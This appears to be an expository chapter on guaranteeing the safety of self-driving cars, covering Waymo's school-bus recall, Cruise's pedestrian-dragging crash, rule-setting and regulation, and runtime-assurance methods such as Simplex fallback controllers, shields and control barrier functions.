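In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses, partly because their software ranked two rules in the wrong order. Waymo gave its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. The cars had features to stop them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes registered a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's signals were still active.

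Waymo identified the fault in October and installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer ranks clearing the way above staying stopped for the bus. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district's lawyers listed 19 violations since the start of the school year in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025). Five came after Waymo had written on 5 November that software updates were in place, although some of those cars may still have been waiting for the fix. One car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads during school-run hours. On 24 November Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow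 Up Austin* whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo recalled the software in December but refused to suspend service, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had documented 23 violations by late January 2026, some of them after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. That count starts three months before the faulty release, so the fault described in the recall report was probably not the only cause.

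An incident in Austin on 12 January had a different cause, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. The robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

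On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

Waymo also says its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers, who used to commit more than 10,000 school bus violations a year in Austin. Comparing the two requires knowing how often each encountered a stopped bus, which the violation counts do not include.

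A safety layer that only prevented collisions would probably not have intervened. With the response time and braking used above, a car passing a bus at 2 m/s can stop in 1.4 metres, so it could keep a safe distance from everyone it detects and still allow for a child stepping out from behind the bus. The law requires a full stop so that the child's safety does not depend on an approaching driver noticing the child in time.

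A safety layer enforcing the temporal-logic formula would have caught the fault in the recall report, since the formula has no exception for a car that is in the way. It would have prevented the January incident only if it had checked the bus's lights independently. If it had relied on the remote assistant, the assistant's wrong answer would have ended the car's duty to wait.

### Who sets the numbers

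Guaranteed rules contain numbers that cannot be derived mathematically, such as the hardest braking to expect from the car in front. IEEE 2846, a standard published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 2022, lists what a safety model must make assumptions about in common traffic situations, including how hard a leading car might brake and how long other road users take to respond. It does not set the values. In the earlier motorway example, a developer who assumes that the leader can brake at up to 6 m/s² gets a minimum distance of 39.6 metres, and one who assumes 9 m/s² gets 64.6 metres.

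Mobileye argues that regulators should set the values because society already balances safety against efficiency. On a residential street, the safest car would crawl in case a child on a fast electric bike shot out from between parked vehicles. No human drives that slowly, and people accept the remaining risk. Speed limits already define part of this balance. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, also want companies to be open about where they draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. Official limits would also help companies like Mobileye, since a manufacturer whose car had kept to them would have a strong defence after a crash.

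As of late 2026, the United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against standards that mostly cover equipment, such as brakes and lamps, and NHTSA investigates suspected defects afterwards. In June it withdrew a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In July it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first performance standards, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026). NHTSA also plans to ask the public how it should assess automated driving, and expects to settle on repeatable tests of driving skills, according to a notice on the Office of Management and Budget's website.

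On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. A self-driving car must at least match a competent human driver and comply with traffic rules, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show this with a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence.

An official quoted in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. Countries that belong to a 1958 agreement will accept one another's approvals. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the United States, Canada and China backed the same text under a separate 1998 agreement, under which the text takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking. The UN working group plans at least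 two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Which crashes a good driver would avoid

To use a competent human driver as a benchmark, someone must decide how quickly that driver reacts and how hard they brake. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how much these choices matter. They trained a simulated vehicle to cause crashes with a self-driving car on city streets. For each crash, they calculated whether a reference driver in the self-driving car's place would have avoided it. If so, they attributed the crash to the self-driving system.

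The first of the three reference drivers comes from an existing UN regulation and brakes gradually harder as the danger grows. It could have avoided 88.7% of the crashes, compared with 79.7% for a Japanese model of a careful and competent driver and 97.1% for RSS. RSS was therefore the strictest standard for the self-driving system.

All three models classed 73.8% of the crashes as avoidable and 2.2% as unavoidable, but they disagreed on the remaining 24%. Xiao and colleagues present the broad agreement as evidence that their method does not rely on one particular model, which is reasonable for a tool that generates test scenarios. But a court or regulator has to judge individual crashes, and the result would depend on the model in about one of every four. Under the UN model, the avoidable share fell to 57.5% at roundabouts, where braking alone resolves fewer conflicts. The avoidable share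 among real crashes could be very different, because the researchers trained the attacking vehicle to cause avoidable ones.

Waymo compared its car with a reference driver after the car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. The child ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle and suffered minor injuries, Blad reports. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its own model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This comparison leaves out what happened before the child appeared. A reference driver who had already slowed for the other children and the crossing guard nearby might have avoided the collision. NHTSA's investigation covers how the car is meant to behave in school zones at drop-off and pick-up times.

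### A short list or a long one

Rules are hard to combine, which is much of the reason to guarantee only a few. Five rules form 10 pairs that might conflict, while fifty form 1,225. The fault in Waymo's recalled software came from the interaction of two sensible rules, one about stopping for school buses and one about not blocking them. A short list also needs fewer measurements and gives the safety layer fewer occasions to intervene unnecessarily. The list can stay the same when a car moves to another state, because stopping distances do not depend on local law.

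Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that safety has to include much more than avoiding crashes. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. A car that stops because it cannot handle a situation may avoid a crash but block a fire engine, so firm braking in lane is not always a safe fallback. In another case, a robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped and lost track of the pedestrian, then dragged the person underneath it while pulling over, which a following-distance rule does not address.

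Such problems can persist even when a fleet has few crashes. An opinion article in Streetsblog USA cites an insurance-industry study in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, but it calls for federal tests of how robotaxis respond to police directions, school buses and other exceptions. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA warned developers in July 2026 about driverless cars entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances. Waymo also had to recall software that could let its cars drive into standing water (NHTSA, 2026) and software that could let them enter closed motorway construction zones.

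Most of these additional rules depend on things the car cannot reliably measure. A car that mistakes floodwater for a wet road will drive into it whether or not the safety layer contains a rule against doing so. Developers have to deal with such cases mainly through better perception, testing and limits on where the car operates. The school-bus rule is a much better candidate for a guarantee, because its meaning is precise and obeying it usually requires only a short wait. A rule that a car must not move off after hitting someone until it has located that person would also be easy to state. To follow these two rules, the car would still need a dependable way to recognise the bus's signals and find the injured person.

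## Handing control to a verified fallback

Once a developer has chosen which rules to guarantee, the safety layer must enforce them. The oldest method is to hand control to a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe whenever the driving controller is about to break a rule. This is the Simplex architecture, which computer scientists first developed for industrial and radar systems whose owners were afraid to update the software.

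### A way to make upgrades safe

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve its product with a minor software change. The line manager refused to install the change because the technician who wrote the original code had left, and the last attempt to modify the code had halted production and cost thousands of dollars.

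Critical systems often run identical software on three computers and follow the majority. This protects against a broken computer but not against a mistake in the software. Majority voting also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one computer, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the whole system fails.

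The solution was to let the two controllers issue different commands as long as both keep the machine within its safety limits. A trusted old controller can then stand by while a new one runs the machine, and take over if the machine gets too close to a limit. In one demonstration, audience members rewrote a computer's control software while it balanced an upright rod. Their changes could improve the balancing but could not make it worse, even though they were free to insert any bugs they liked.

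Lui Sha later called this principle "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha illustrates it with sorting in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have verified and a fast one that is too complex to verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, delete or change any item. A short check then goes through the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct.

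A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. But the system can safely carry it out if the trusted controller could still handle the resulting state. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

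### One control cycle

In a car, the complex part is the driving controller and the trusted part is the fallback controller. Papers on Simplex usually call these the advanced controller and the baseline controller. A *decision module* switches between them.

The decision module relies on a *recoverable region*, which is a set of safe situations. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines it as a region that the system never leaves once the fallback controller takes over inside it. The car in the earlier example, five metres behind another at 30 m/s, had not crashed, but it was outside this region.

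Each control cycle has four steps:

1. Perception supplies the current gap and speeds.
2. The driving controller proposes a command.
3. The decision module works out whether the car is sure to stay in the recoverable region until the next check if it carries out that command.
4. If so, the decision module passes the command on. Otherwise, it gives control to the fallback controller.

The switch takes time to have an effect. A common way to allow for the wait between checks is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin that depends on the length of that wait and how fast the situation can get worse. In the earlier motorway example, both cars travel at 30 m/s. Suppose the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds and the brakes act 0.4 seconds after it orders a switch. For a 0.4-second delay, the RSS formula gives a minimum distance of 53.3 metres.

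Suppose the leader brakes at 8 m/s² just after a check, while the car behind is accelerating at 3 m/s². The gap hardly changes in the next 0.1 seconds, but the minimum distance grows at about 50 metres per second because the leader's stopping distance shrinks while the follower's grows. The margin therefore has to be about five metres. Adding it gives a distance within a few centimetres of the 58.35 metres that the formula gives for a response time of half a second, which covers both delays.

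If the gap is 60 metres when the leader starts to brake, the car passes that check. At the next check the gap is 59.9 metres, but the minimum has risen to 63.4 metres, so the decision module switches to the fallback controller. The car may keep accelerating for another 0.4 seconds before the braking takes effect. It then brakes at 5 m/s² and stops 1.65 metres behind the leader.

The decision module must also decide when to hand control back to the driving controller. If it did so as soon as the gap reached the minimum, the driving controller might immediately close the gap again, and the car would keep alternating between braking and accelerating. Eberhart and colleagues avoid this by using a larger margin for handing back than for taking over. For example, with margins of two and ten metres at 30 m/s, the fallback controller would take over when the gap fell below 60.35 metres and give up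 control only when it rose above 68.35 metres.

Even with these margins, the car could in theory switch back and forth between controllers for ever and never reach its destination. Eberhart and colleagues prevent this either by limiting how many times the fallback controller can hand back control, or by adding a timer that keeps it in charge for a minimum period and allows no more handbacks after a deadline. Proving that the car arrives requires one of these remedies, but proving that it avoids collisions does not.

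### Why the driving controller can be a black box

The safety argument uses the same induction as the first motorway example, with the invariant that the car is in the recoverable region. It depends on three facts: the car starts in the region, the decision module passes on a command only if the car is guaranteed to stay there until the next check, and the fallback controller keeps the car there once it takes over.

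None of these facts concerns how the driving controller chooses its commands. In their formal version, Eberhart and colleagues assume nothing about the controller except, for lane changes, that it cannot skip a lane, which is true of any car. Developers can therefore retrain the network as often as they like without a new proof. Sha makes the same point with a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify how the patient will behave, so the pump has to be safe however often they press the button.

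A retrained network can still make the car worse to ride in. If it follows other vehicles more closely than the old one did, the fallback controller will brake more often. The proof remains valid, but the developer has to test the car's comfort and progress again.

| Part of the system | What engineers must establish |
|---|---|
| Fallback controller | From anywhere in the recoverable region, it keeps the car in the region |
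| Decision module | It switches while the fallback controller can still succeed |
| Computer and operating system | The driving controller cannot corrupt, delay or crash the other two |
| Perception | The gap and speeds are accurate enough for the calculation |
| Driving controller | Nothing |

According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. The guarantee is lost if an operating-system crash also stops the fallback controller or the decision module. One precaution that Sha and colleagues described in 1995 was to give the trusted software priority on the processor. Sha later proposed putting it on a separate chip, where an operating-system fault could not affect it.

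*An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) notes that many papers assume a verified fallback controller and a correct switch without verifying them. Without that verification, the architecture guarantees nothing. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) adds that engineers have to design the switching rule for each system, which makes the work hard to reuse.

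Verification tools usually cannot calculate the recoverable region exactly. They find a smaller region that is certain to be safe, so the car switches to the fallback controller more often than it needs to. Maderbacher and colleagues enlarge this region while the system is running. When the driving controller tries to leave it, the fallback controller takes over, and the software then tries to prove that the place the car was heading for is also recoverable. If the proof succeeds, the driving controller may take the car there next time. Handovers are abrupt, which is one reason to use filters that slightly adjust an unsafe command instead.

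*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) leaves even the fallback controller unverified in advance and relies on checks made while the system is running. Safety therefore depends on these checks being correct and finishing in time. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft despite occasionally issuing unsafe commands.

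### RSS as the fallback, in two layers

An RSS rule fits both verified roles. The decision module checks the rule's condition, such as the minimum following distance, and the fallback controller carries out the proper response. Simplex requires a proof that the response is safe whenever the condition is true, and the RSS rule comes with one. Other researchers had already recommended this use of RSS, and Eberhart and colleagues were the first to formally prove the resulting architecture safe.

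They also dealt with the weakness of the goal-aware rule for pulling over, its assumption that the other cars hold their speeds. In *layered Simplex*, the goal-aware controller is the fallback for the driving controller. The goal-aware controller's own fallback is the ordinary following-distance controller, which does not need that assumption.

This works only if the second fallback can still succeed when the first one's assumption fails. The goal-aware controller therefore keeps control only while three things are true:

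- No other car is speeding up or slowing down.
- The car has a safe following distance in its own lane.
- It also has a safe following distance in any lane that it is about to enter.

If a car ahead starts to brake, the first condition fails, but the following distances were safe until that moment, so the simpler controller can take over and brake.

To express this, Eberhart and colleagues extend the Hoare quadruple to a *Hoare quintuple*, A : [P] α [Q] : G. As before, P is true at the start, α is the driving program and Q is true at the end. The new form separates A, which is assumed throughout, from G, which the car guarantees throughout. The layered system satisfies two quintuples. In the first, A is that the other cars hold their speeds, and Q is that the car has stopped in the right place. In the second, A is that the other cars may change speed but those behind keep a safe distance,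 and Q doesn't specify where the car ends up. In both, G rules out a collision.

The group tested the system in simulation, using a research planner from Mazda as the driving controller. At each step, the planner generates many short paths and picks the one that scores best. The simulations varied the stopping place, the cars' starting positions and speeds, and whether and when the other cars braked. There were no collisions, and the car reached the shoulder in every run where the other cars held their speeds.

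Eberhart and colleagues describe two runs in which another car braked. In both, the self-driving car started at 14 m/s and the others at 10 m/s, with one almost alongside and another 30 metres ahead. The goal-aware controller soon took over and began to accelerate to merge in front of the car alongside.

In the first run, the stopping place was 180 metres away. The car ahead braked at 3 m/s² for half a second, which slowed it by only 1.5 m/s. The following-distance controller took over and braked. Once the disturbance had passed, the goal-aware controller regained control, merged in front as planned and reached the stopping place.

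In the second run, the stopping place was 120 metres away and the car ahead braked for two seconds, slowing by 6 m/s, so merging in front was no longer safe. When the goal-aware controller regained control, it braked, merged behind and still stopped at the intended place. The car can therefore recover from a broken assumption, but two selected runs do not show how often it would.

### A learned driver with a fallback

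Chen, Sun and colleagues presented *Simplex-Drive*, an early system whose driving controller is a neural network, in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles* (2021). They trained the network by *reinforcement learning*, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The fallback controller works out which velocities would lead to a collision with any nearby vehicle and chooses one that would not. A verified switch selects between the two controllers.

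Chen and colleagues proved the design correct and simulated lane changes in dense traffic. In the simulations, the car stayed safe even when the learned controller strayed towards danger, with no loss of driving performance. The proof is still conditional because the fallback's method, in its basic form, assumes that other vehicles keep their current speed and direction. The same kind of assumption failed in the pull-over runs.

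A Simplex layer that checks only driving safety can miss faults that stop a car from completing its mission. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested a simulated car with faulty route commands, such as commands to skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted area. The car completed its mission in about 44% of 108 runs without a safety layer, and in the same share with a Simplex layer that checked only driving safety. Success rose to 73% with a monitor that also predicted whether the car could still complete its mission.

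The Simplex layer did not malfunction when the car skipped checkpoints, because its specification covered only collisions and similar dangers. The broader monitor also used its fallback more often, about 5.4 times per run compared with 1.4 for the Simplex layer.

### When the fallback causes the harm

The Simplex proof holds only if the fallback controller is safe to hand control to. This can be hard to ensure. In a crash in San Francisco, for example, a robotaxi run by General Motors' company Cruise dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Cruise hired a law firm and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and released their findings (Cruise, 2024).

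On the evening of 2 October 2023, the robotaxi was crossing a junction beside a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead. The robotaxi hit her 0.78 seconds later at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), and its front wheel ran over her. It stopped about 1.8 seconds after the impact.

The software's next action depended on how it classified the impact. It would make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors detected little of the pedestrian except one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, and the software wrongly recorded a side collision. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not treat this as a place to stop.

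The robotaxi set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped only because the software detected a mismatch in the wheels' rotation and treated it as a malfunction. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software carried out the response designed for a side collision, but no side collision had occurred. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 units because the collision-detection system could wrongly make a car try to pull over after a crash (NHTSA, 2023).

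No Simplex theorem would have covered the first impact. At 18.4 mph, with the half-second response and braking of 5 m/s² used in the earlier examples, a car needs about 11 metres to stop. The pedestrian landed 6.5 metres away, so another driver's action had put the robotaxi outside the recoverable region. The proof does not apply there, but a fallback controller still has to act. Engineers therefore also have to design it for situations in which it can no longer prevent a crash.

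The dragging is closer to the problem layered Simplex addresses. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under or in front of the car. A layered design would have to include this in its switching condition, and the car would stay where it was unless it could confirm that the way was clear. Cruise's software moved the car without confirming this, and it chose between the two fallbacks using the same perception system that had lost track of the pedestrian.

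Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that the car should have needed at least a remote assistant's approval before moving again. Remote assistants had connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. Waiting for approval would have prevented the dragging, but a rule requiring it would also leave cars blocking the road after minor bumps.

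### Why stopping is not always safe

When something goes wrong, a robotaxi tries to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that this only means a stable, stopped position, which need not be the lowest-risk option available. In the Cruise crash, staying put would have been much better than pulling over, but it would still have left a badly injured person under the car.

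In some places, stopping is itself dangerous. A car that stops in a fast motorway lane relies on every driver behind to notice it, and one that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train. San Francisco's fire chief described robotaxis freezing at emergency scenes for up to 30 minutes, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*.

Whether a safe fallback exists therefore depends on the specification. If the only rule is never to hit the car in front, a car that has stopped behind it is safe for ever. If the rules also forbid blocking a fire engine or standing on a railway line, a stationary car may already be breaking them. Aircraft designers always face this problem because an aircraft in flight cannot stop, so the secondary controller in the Boeing 777 keeps it flying. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example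 of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground and whose fallback is a set manoeuvre of rolling and pulling up.

Engineers can rule out some bad stopping places in advance by shrinking the recoverable region. For instance, a car five metres long might enter a level crossing only when it has at least five metres of free road on the far side. Engineers can also provide several fallbacks for different situations, but they then have to work out a recoverable region for each one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching is limited by how well engineers can do this.

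On a motorway, the better fallback is usually to pull over onto the hard shoulder. But if nearby drivers change speed, the car may be unable to reach it and have to stop in a lane of moving traffic.

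## Correcting unsafe commands one at a time

A fallback controller takes over all the driving, even when the driving controller's command was only slightly unsafe. Suppose a car needs to brake at 2.5 m/s² and the driving controller commands 2 m/s². If a Simplex decision module rejects the command, the car brakes at the fallback's full 5 m/s². A *safety filter* instead changes the command as little as possible, here to 2.5 m/s², and leaves the driving controller in control.

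### Removing the unsafe actions

The simplest filters suit a machine that chooses from a short list of actions. A *shield* is a program that works out which actions are safe in each situation and removes the rest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, where trial and error during training can cause accidents.

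Engineers supply a safety specification in temporal logic and a simplified model of the surroundings. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which, at each turn, the surroundings make a move and the machine picks an action. The machine loses if it ever enters a forbidden state. The algorithm starts with the set of forbidden states and repeatedly adds every state from which the surroundings could force the machine into the set, until there are none left to add. The shield allows an action only if it is sure to lead to a state outside this set.

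One of the paper's examples is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. The valve lets in up to two litres a second and, once opened, has to stay open for at least three seconds. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore fill the tank, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. The game for this small problem already has 602 states.

A shield can give the learning program a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can check the program's choice afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement also works with a finished controller that nobody can retrain. But a program that trains behind such a shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

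Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields always enforce the specification and remove an action only if it could lead to a violation under the model. They also tested a toy self-driving car that learned to circle a block on a 480-by-480-pixel map. Their software computed the shield in two seconds. The shielded car never hit a wall and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training.

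The researchers say the main drawback is the need for a model. Positions and speeds in real traffic are continuous, so a few hundred states cannot represent them adequately. However, engineers can also derive shields from machine-checked proofs about continuous motion.

### Allowing a small risk

A classical shield removes every action that could lead to a crash, however unlikely the crash is. On a real road this might leave the car with almost no actions to choose from. *Probabilistic shields* instead keep the probability of a crash below a chosen limit.

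Older shields judge each action separately and block it if it raises the risk by more than a set amount. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this does not guarantee safety, because several acceptable increases can add up to an unacceptable risk. In one simulated task with a limit of 1%, such a shield blocked no actions, and the controller failed with a probability of 47.9%.

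They also prove that, once some risk is allowed, no shield can always enforce the limit without interfering with any controller that already meets it. Suppose that a car is equally likely to end up on road A or road B, and that the limit on the probability of a crash is 50%. On each road the car can drive carefully and never crash, or drive recklessly and always crash. A controller that is reckless on only one of the roads crashes half the time, so it meets the limit. If the shield blocks reckless driving on either road, it interferes with a controller that meets the limit. If it blocks reckless driving on neither, it allows a controller that is reckless on both and always crashes. The right decision on road A depends on what the controller would have done on road B, and the shield has no information about that.

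Heck and colleagues therefore aim for shields that cannot allow anything more without exceeding the limit. In the example, such a shield might allow reckless driving on road A and forbid it on road B. Their software starts by allowing only the safest actions, then adds the controller's own choices one at a time, keeping each addition only if the worst behaviour the shield would then allow meets the limit. In a simulated drone delivery with a 20% limit, a classical shield allowed 20.7% of the controller's actions and one of the new shields allowed 65.6%. The slowest new shield handled about 700 checks a second.

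Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the conflict by requiring the controller to divide its remaining *violation budget* (the probability of failure that it may still use up) among the situations that could follow each action. To drive recklessly on road A, a controller would assign 100% to road A and nothing to road B, which averages 50%. The shield can then make it drive carefully on road B. Under some technical conditions, this lets the shield enforce the limit without ruling out any safe way of driving, but developers have to build or train the controller to manage a budget.

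The method also works when the true probabilities are unknown. It estimates a range for each probability from samples and assumes the worst values within those ranges. If an action has led to no crashes in 10 trials, a standard 95% interval still allows a crash probability of up to 31%. That upper bound falls to 0.37% after 1,000 crash-free trials and to 0.018% after 20,000. In tests on small simulated environments, having few samples sometimes made the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the limit. A shield could always be built using a single best estimate for each probability, but such shields often broke the limit.

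The classical guarantee was that a violation never happens if the model is right, whereas the new one is that the probability of a violation stays below the limit, with 95% confidence in the estimates.

### A barrier in front of the obstacle

A car can brake or steer by any amount, rather than choosing from a short list of actions. A *control barrier function* handles these continuous commands. It is a function h of the car's present state that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) trace the idea to Nagumo's proof in the 1940s that, under mild conditions, a system stays in the safe states if h never decreases when it is zero.

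A filter based on Nagumo's condition alone would do nothing until the last moment and then intervene abruptly. A rule that h must never decrease at all would be far too strict, because the car could never use up any of its spare room. The modern condition allows h to decrease, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that engineers choose. (The general theory allows other increasing functions of h on the right-hand side.) If the condition always holds, h at time t is at least its starting value multiplied by e^(−α·t). If h starts above zero, this lower bound shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so the car stays safe.

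Suppose that a car is driving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle at distance d, and that it can brake at up to B. Its stopping distance is v²/(2·B), so a suitable function is the road left over after a full stop:

h = d − v²/(2·B)

At v = 20 m/s, B = 5 m/s² and d = 60 m, the stopping distance is 40 metres and h is 20 metres. If the car brakes at b, the distance to the obstacle shrinks by v metres each second, while the stopping distance shrinks by v·b/B. So

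dh/dt = −v + v·b/B = −20 + 4·b.

With α = 0.5, the condition is −20 + 4·b ≥ −10, so the car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more. With α = 1, it is −20 + 4·b ≥ −20, so the car only has to stop accelerating. If h has fallen to zero, the condition is −20 + 4·b ≥ 0 for any α, and the car must brake at the full 5 m/s².

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem to find the command closest to the driving controller's among all those that meet the condition, which form the control envelope. With α = 0.5, a command to accelerate at 1 m/s² becomes braking at 2.5 m/s², while a command to brake at 3 m/s² passes through unchanged. A formula gives the answer when there is a single condition, but with steering and several conditions the computer has to solve a *quadratic programme*, a standard type of problem that robots can solve hundreds of times a second.

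The choice of α determines how early the filter intervenes. For a car that wants to hold 20 m/s, the braking starts at these distances:

| α | Distance at which braking starts | Spare room at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 m | 40 m |
| 1 | 60 m | 20 m |
| 2 | 50 m | 10 m |
| 10 | 42 m | 2 m |

As α grows, the filter behaves more like a switch to a fallback controller. Such a switch would let the car hold its speed until about 40 metres and then brake at a constant 5 m/s² until it stops. With α = 0.5, the braking builds up gradually from 80 metres, peaks at about 3.7 m/s² after nearly five seconds and then eases off. This gives passengers a gentler stop, but the car starts slowing 40 metres earlier than it has to.

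The proof assumes that the condition holds at every instant, but a real computer updates its commands in steps. With α = 1 in the example, the filter lets the car hold its speed. If the car does so for a tenth of a second, h falls to 18.0 metres, slightly below the 18.1 metres that the condition guarantees. Engineers add a small margin to cover the difference, as they do in Simplex.

### When no command is good enough

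A filter can guarantee safety only if at least one available command meets its condition. Whether there is one depends on the choice of h. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, designed a cruise control that treated a safe gap as a condition it must always meet and the driver's chosen speed as a goal it could give up. Their first version used a simple rule of thumb, a gap of at least 1.8 seconds:

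h = d − 1.8·v

This takes no account of how hard the car can brake. Suppose the car is approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 m/s and the gap has shrunk to 36 metres, so that h is zero. To stop h from falling, the car would have to brake at 20/1.8, or about 11 m/s², which is more than most cars can manage even on a dry road. In the researchers' first simulation, acceleration and braking exceeded the comfort limits they had in mind. They then derived functions that include the braking limit, as d − v²/(2·B) does, so that a car in a safe state can always stay in one within its limits.

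Several conditions together can also leave no solution. One might require braking for the car in front while another forbids it because of the car behind. The RSS rules avoid this conflict. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that engineers can run in advance to find where a solution is certain to exist. The tests cover only systems with linear equations of motion.

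The equations also have to match the vehicle. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, tested a barrier-function filter on a full-size lorry tractor. It worked in simulation, but the real lorry failed to keep a safe distance when the vehicle ahead braked hard, because the equations left out some of the brakes' behaviour. The team measured the error and added a term that made the lorry brake earlier and harder, which restored the safe distance. Their theory also gives a weaker guarantee for errors of a known size, by calculating how far h could fall below zero.

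### Computing the point of no return

School mechanics is enough to find a suitable h for a stationary obstacle, but few people could write down a formula for a car merging between two others on a bend. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* instead computes h by finding every state from which a crash can still be avoided.

The calculation resembles the game behind a shield but deals with continuous motion. The computer divides the possible states into a fine grid and marks the crashes. It then works backwards in time, marking each state from which every available command could lead to a marked state, until it finds no new ones. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, call the marked states the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which failure is inevitable. In practice the computer stores a number for each state,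 the *safety value*, which is negative inside the tube and gives the remaining safety margin outside it.

In the stationary-obstacle example, the calculation would reproduce the formula d − v²/(2·B) as the boundary between the two sets. It also works where there is no formula, and it finds the largest possible set of safe states, whereas a hand-made h often leaves some out.

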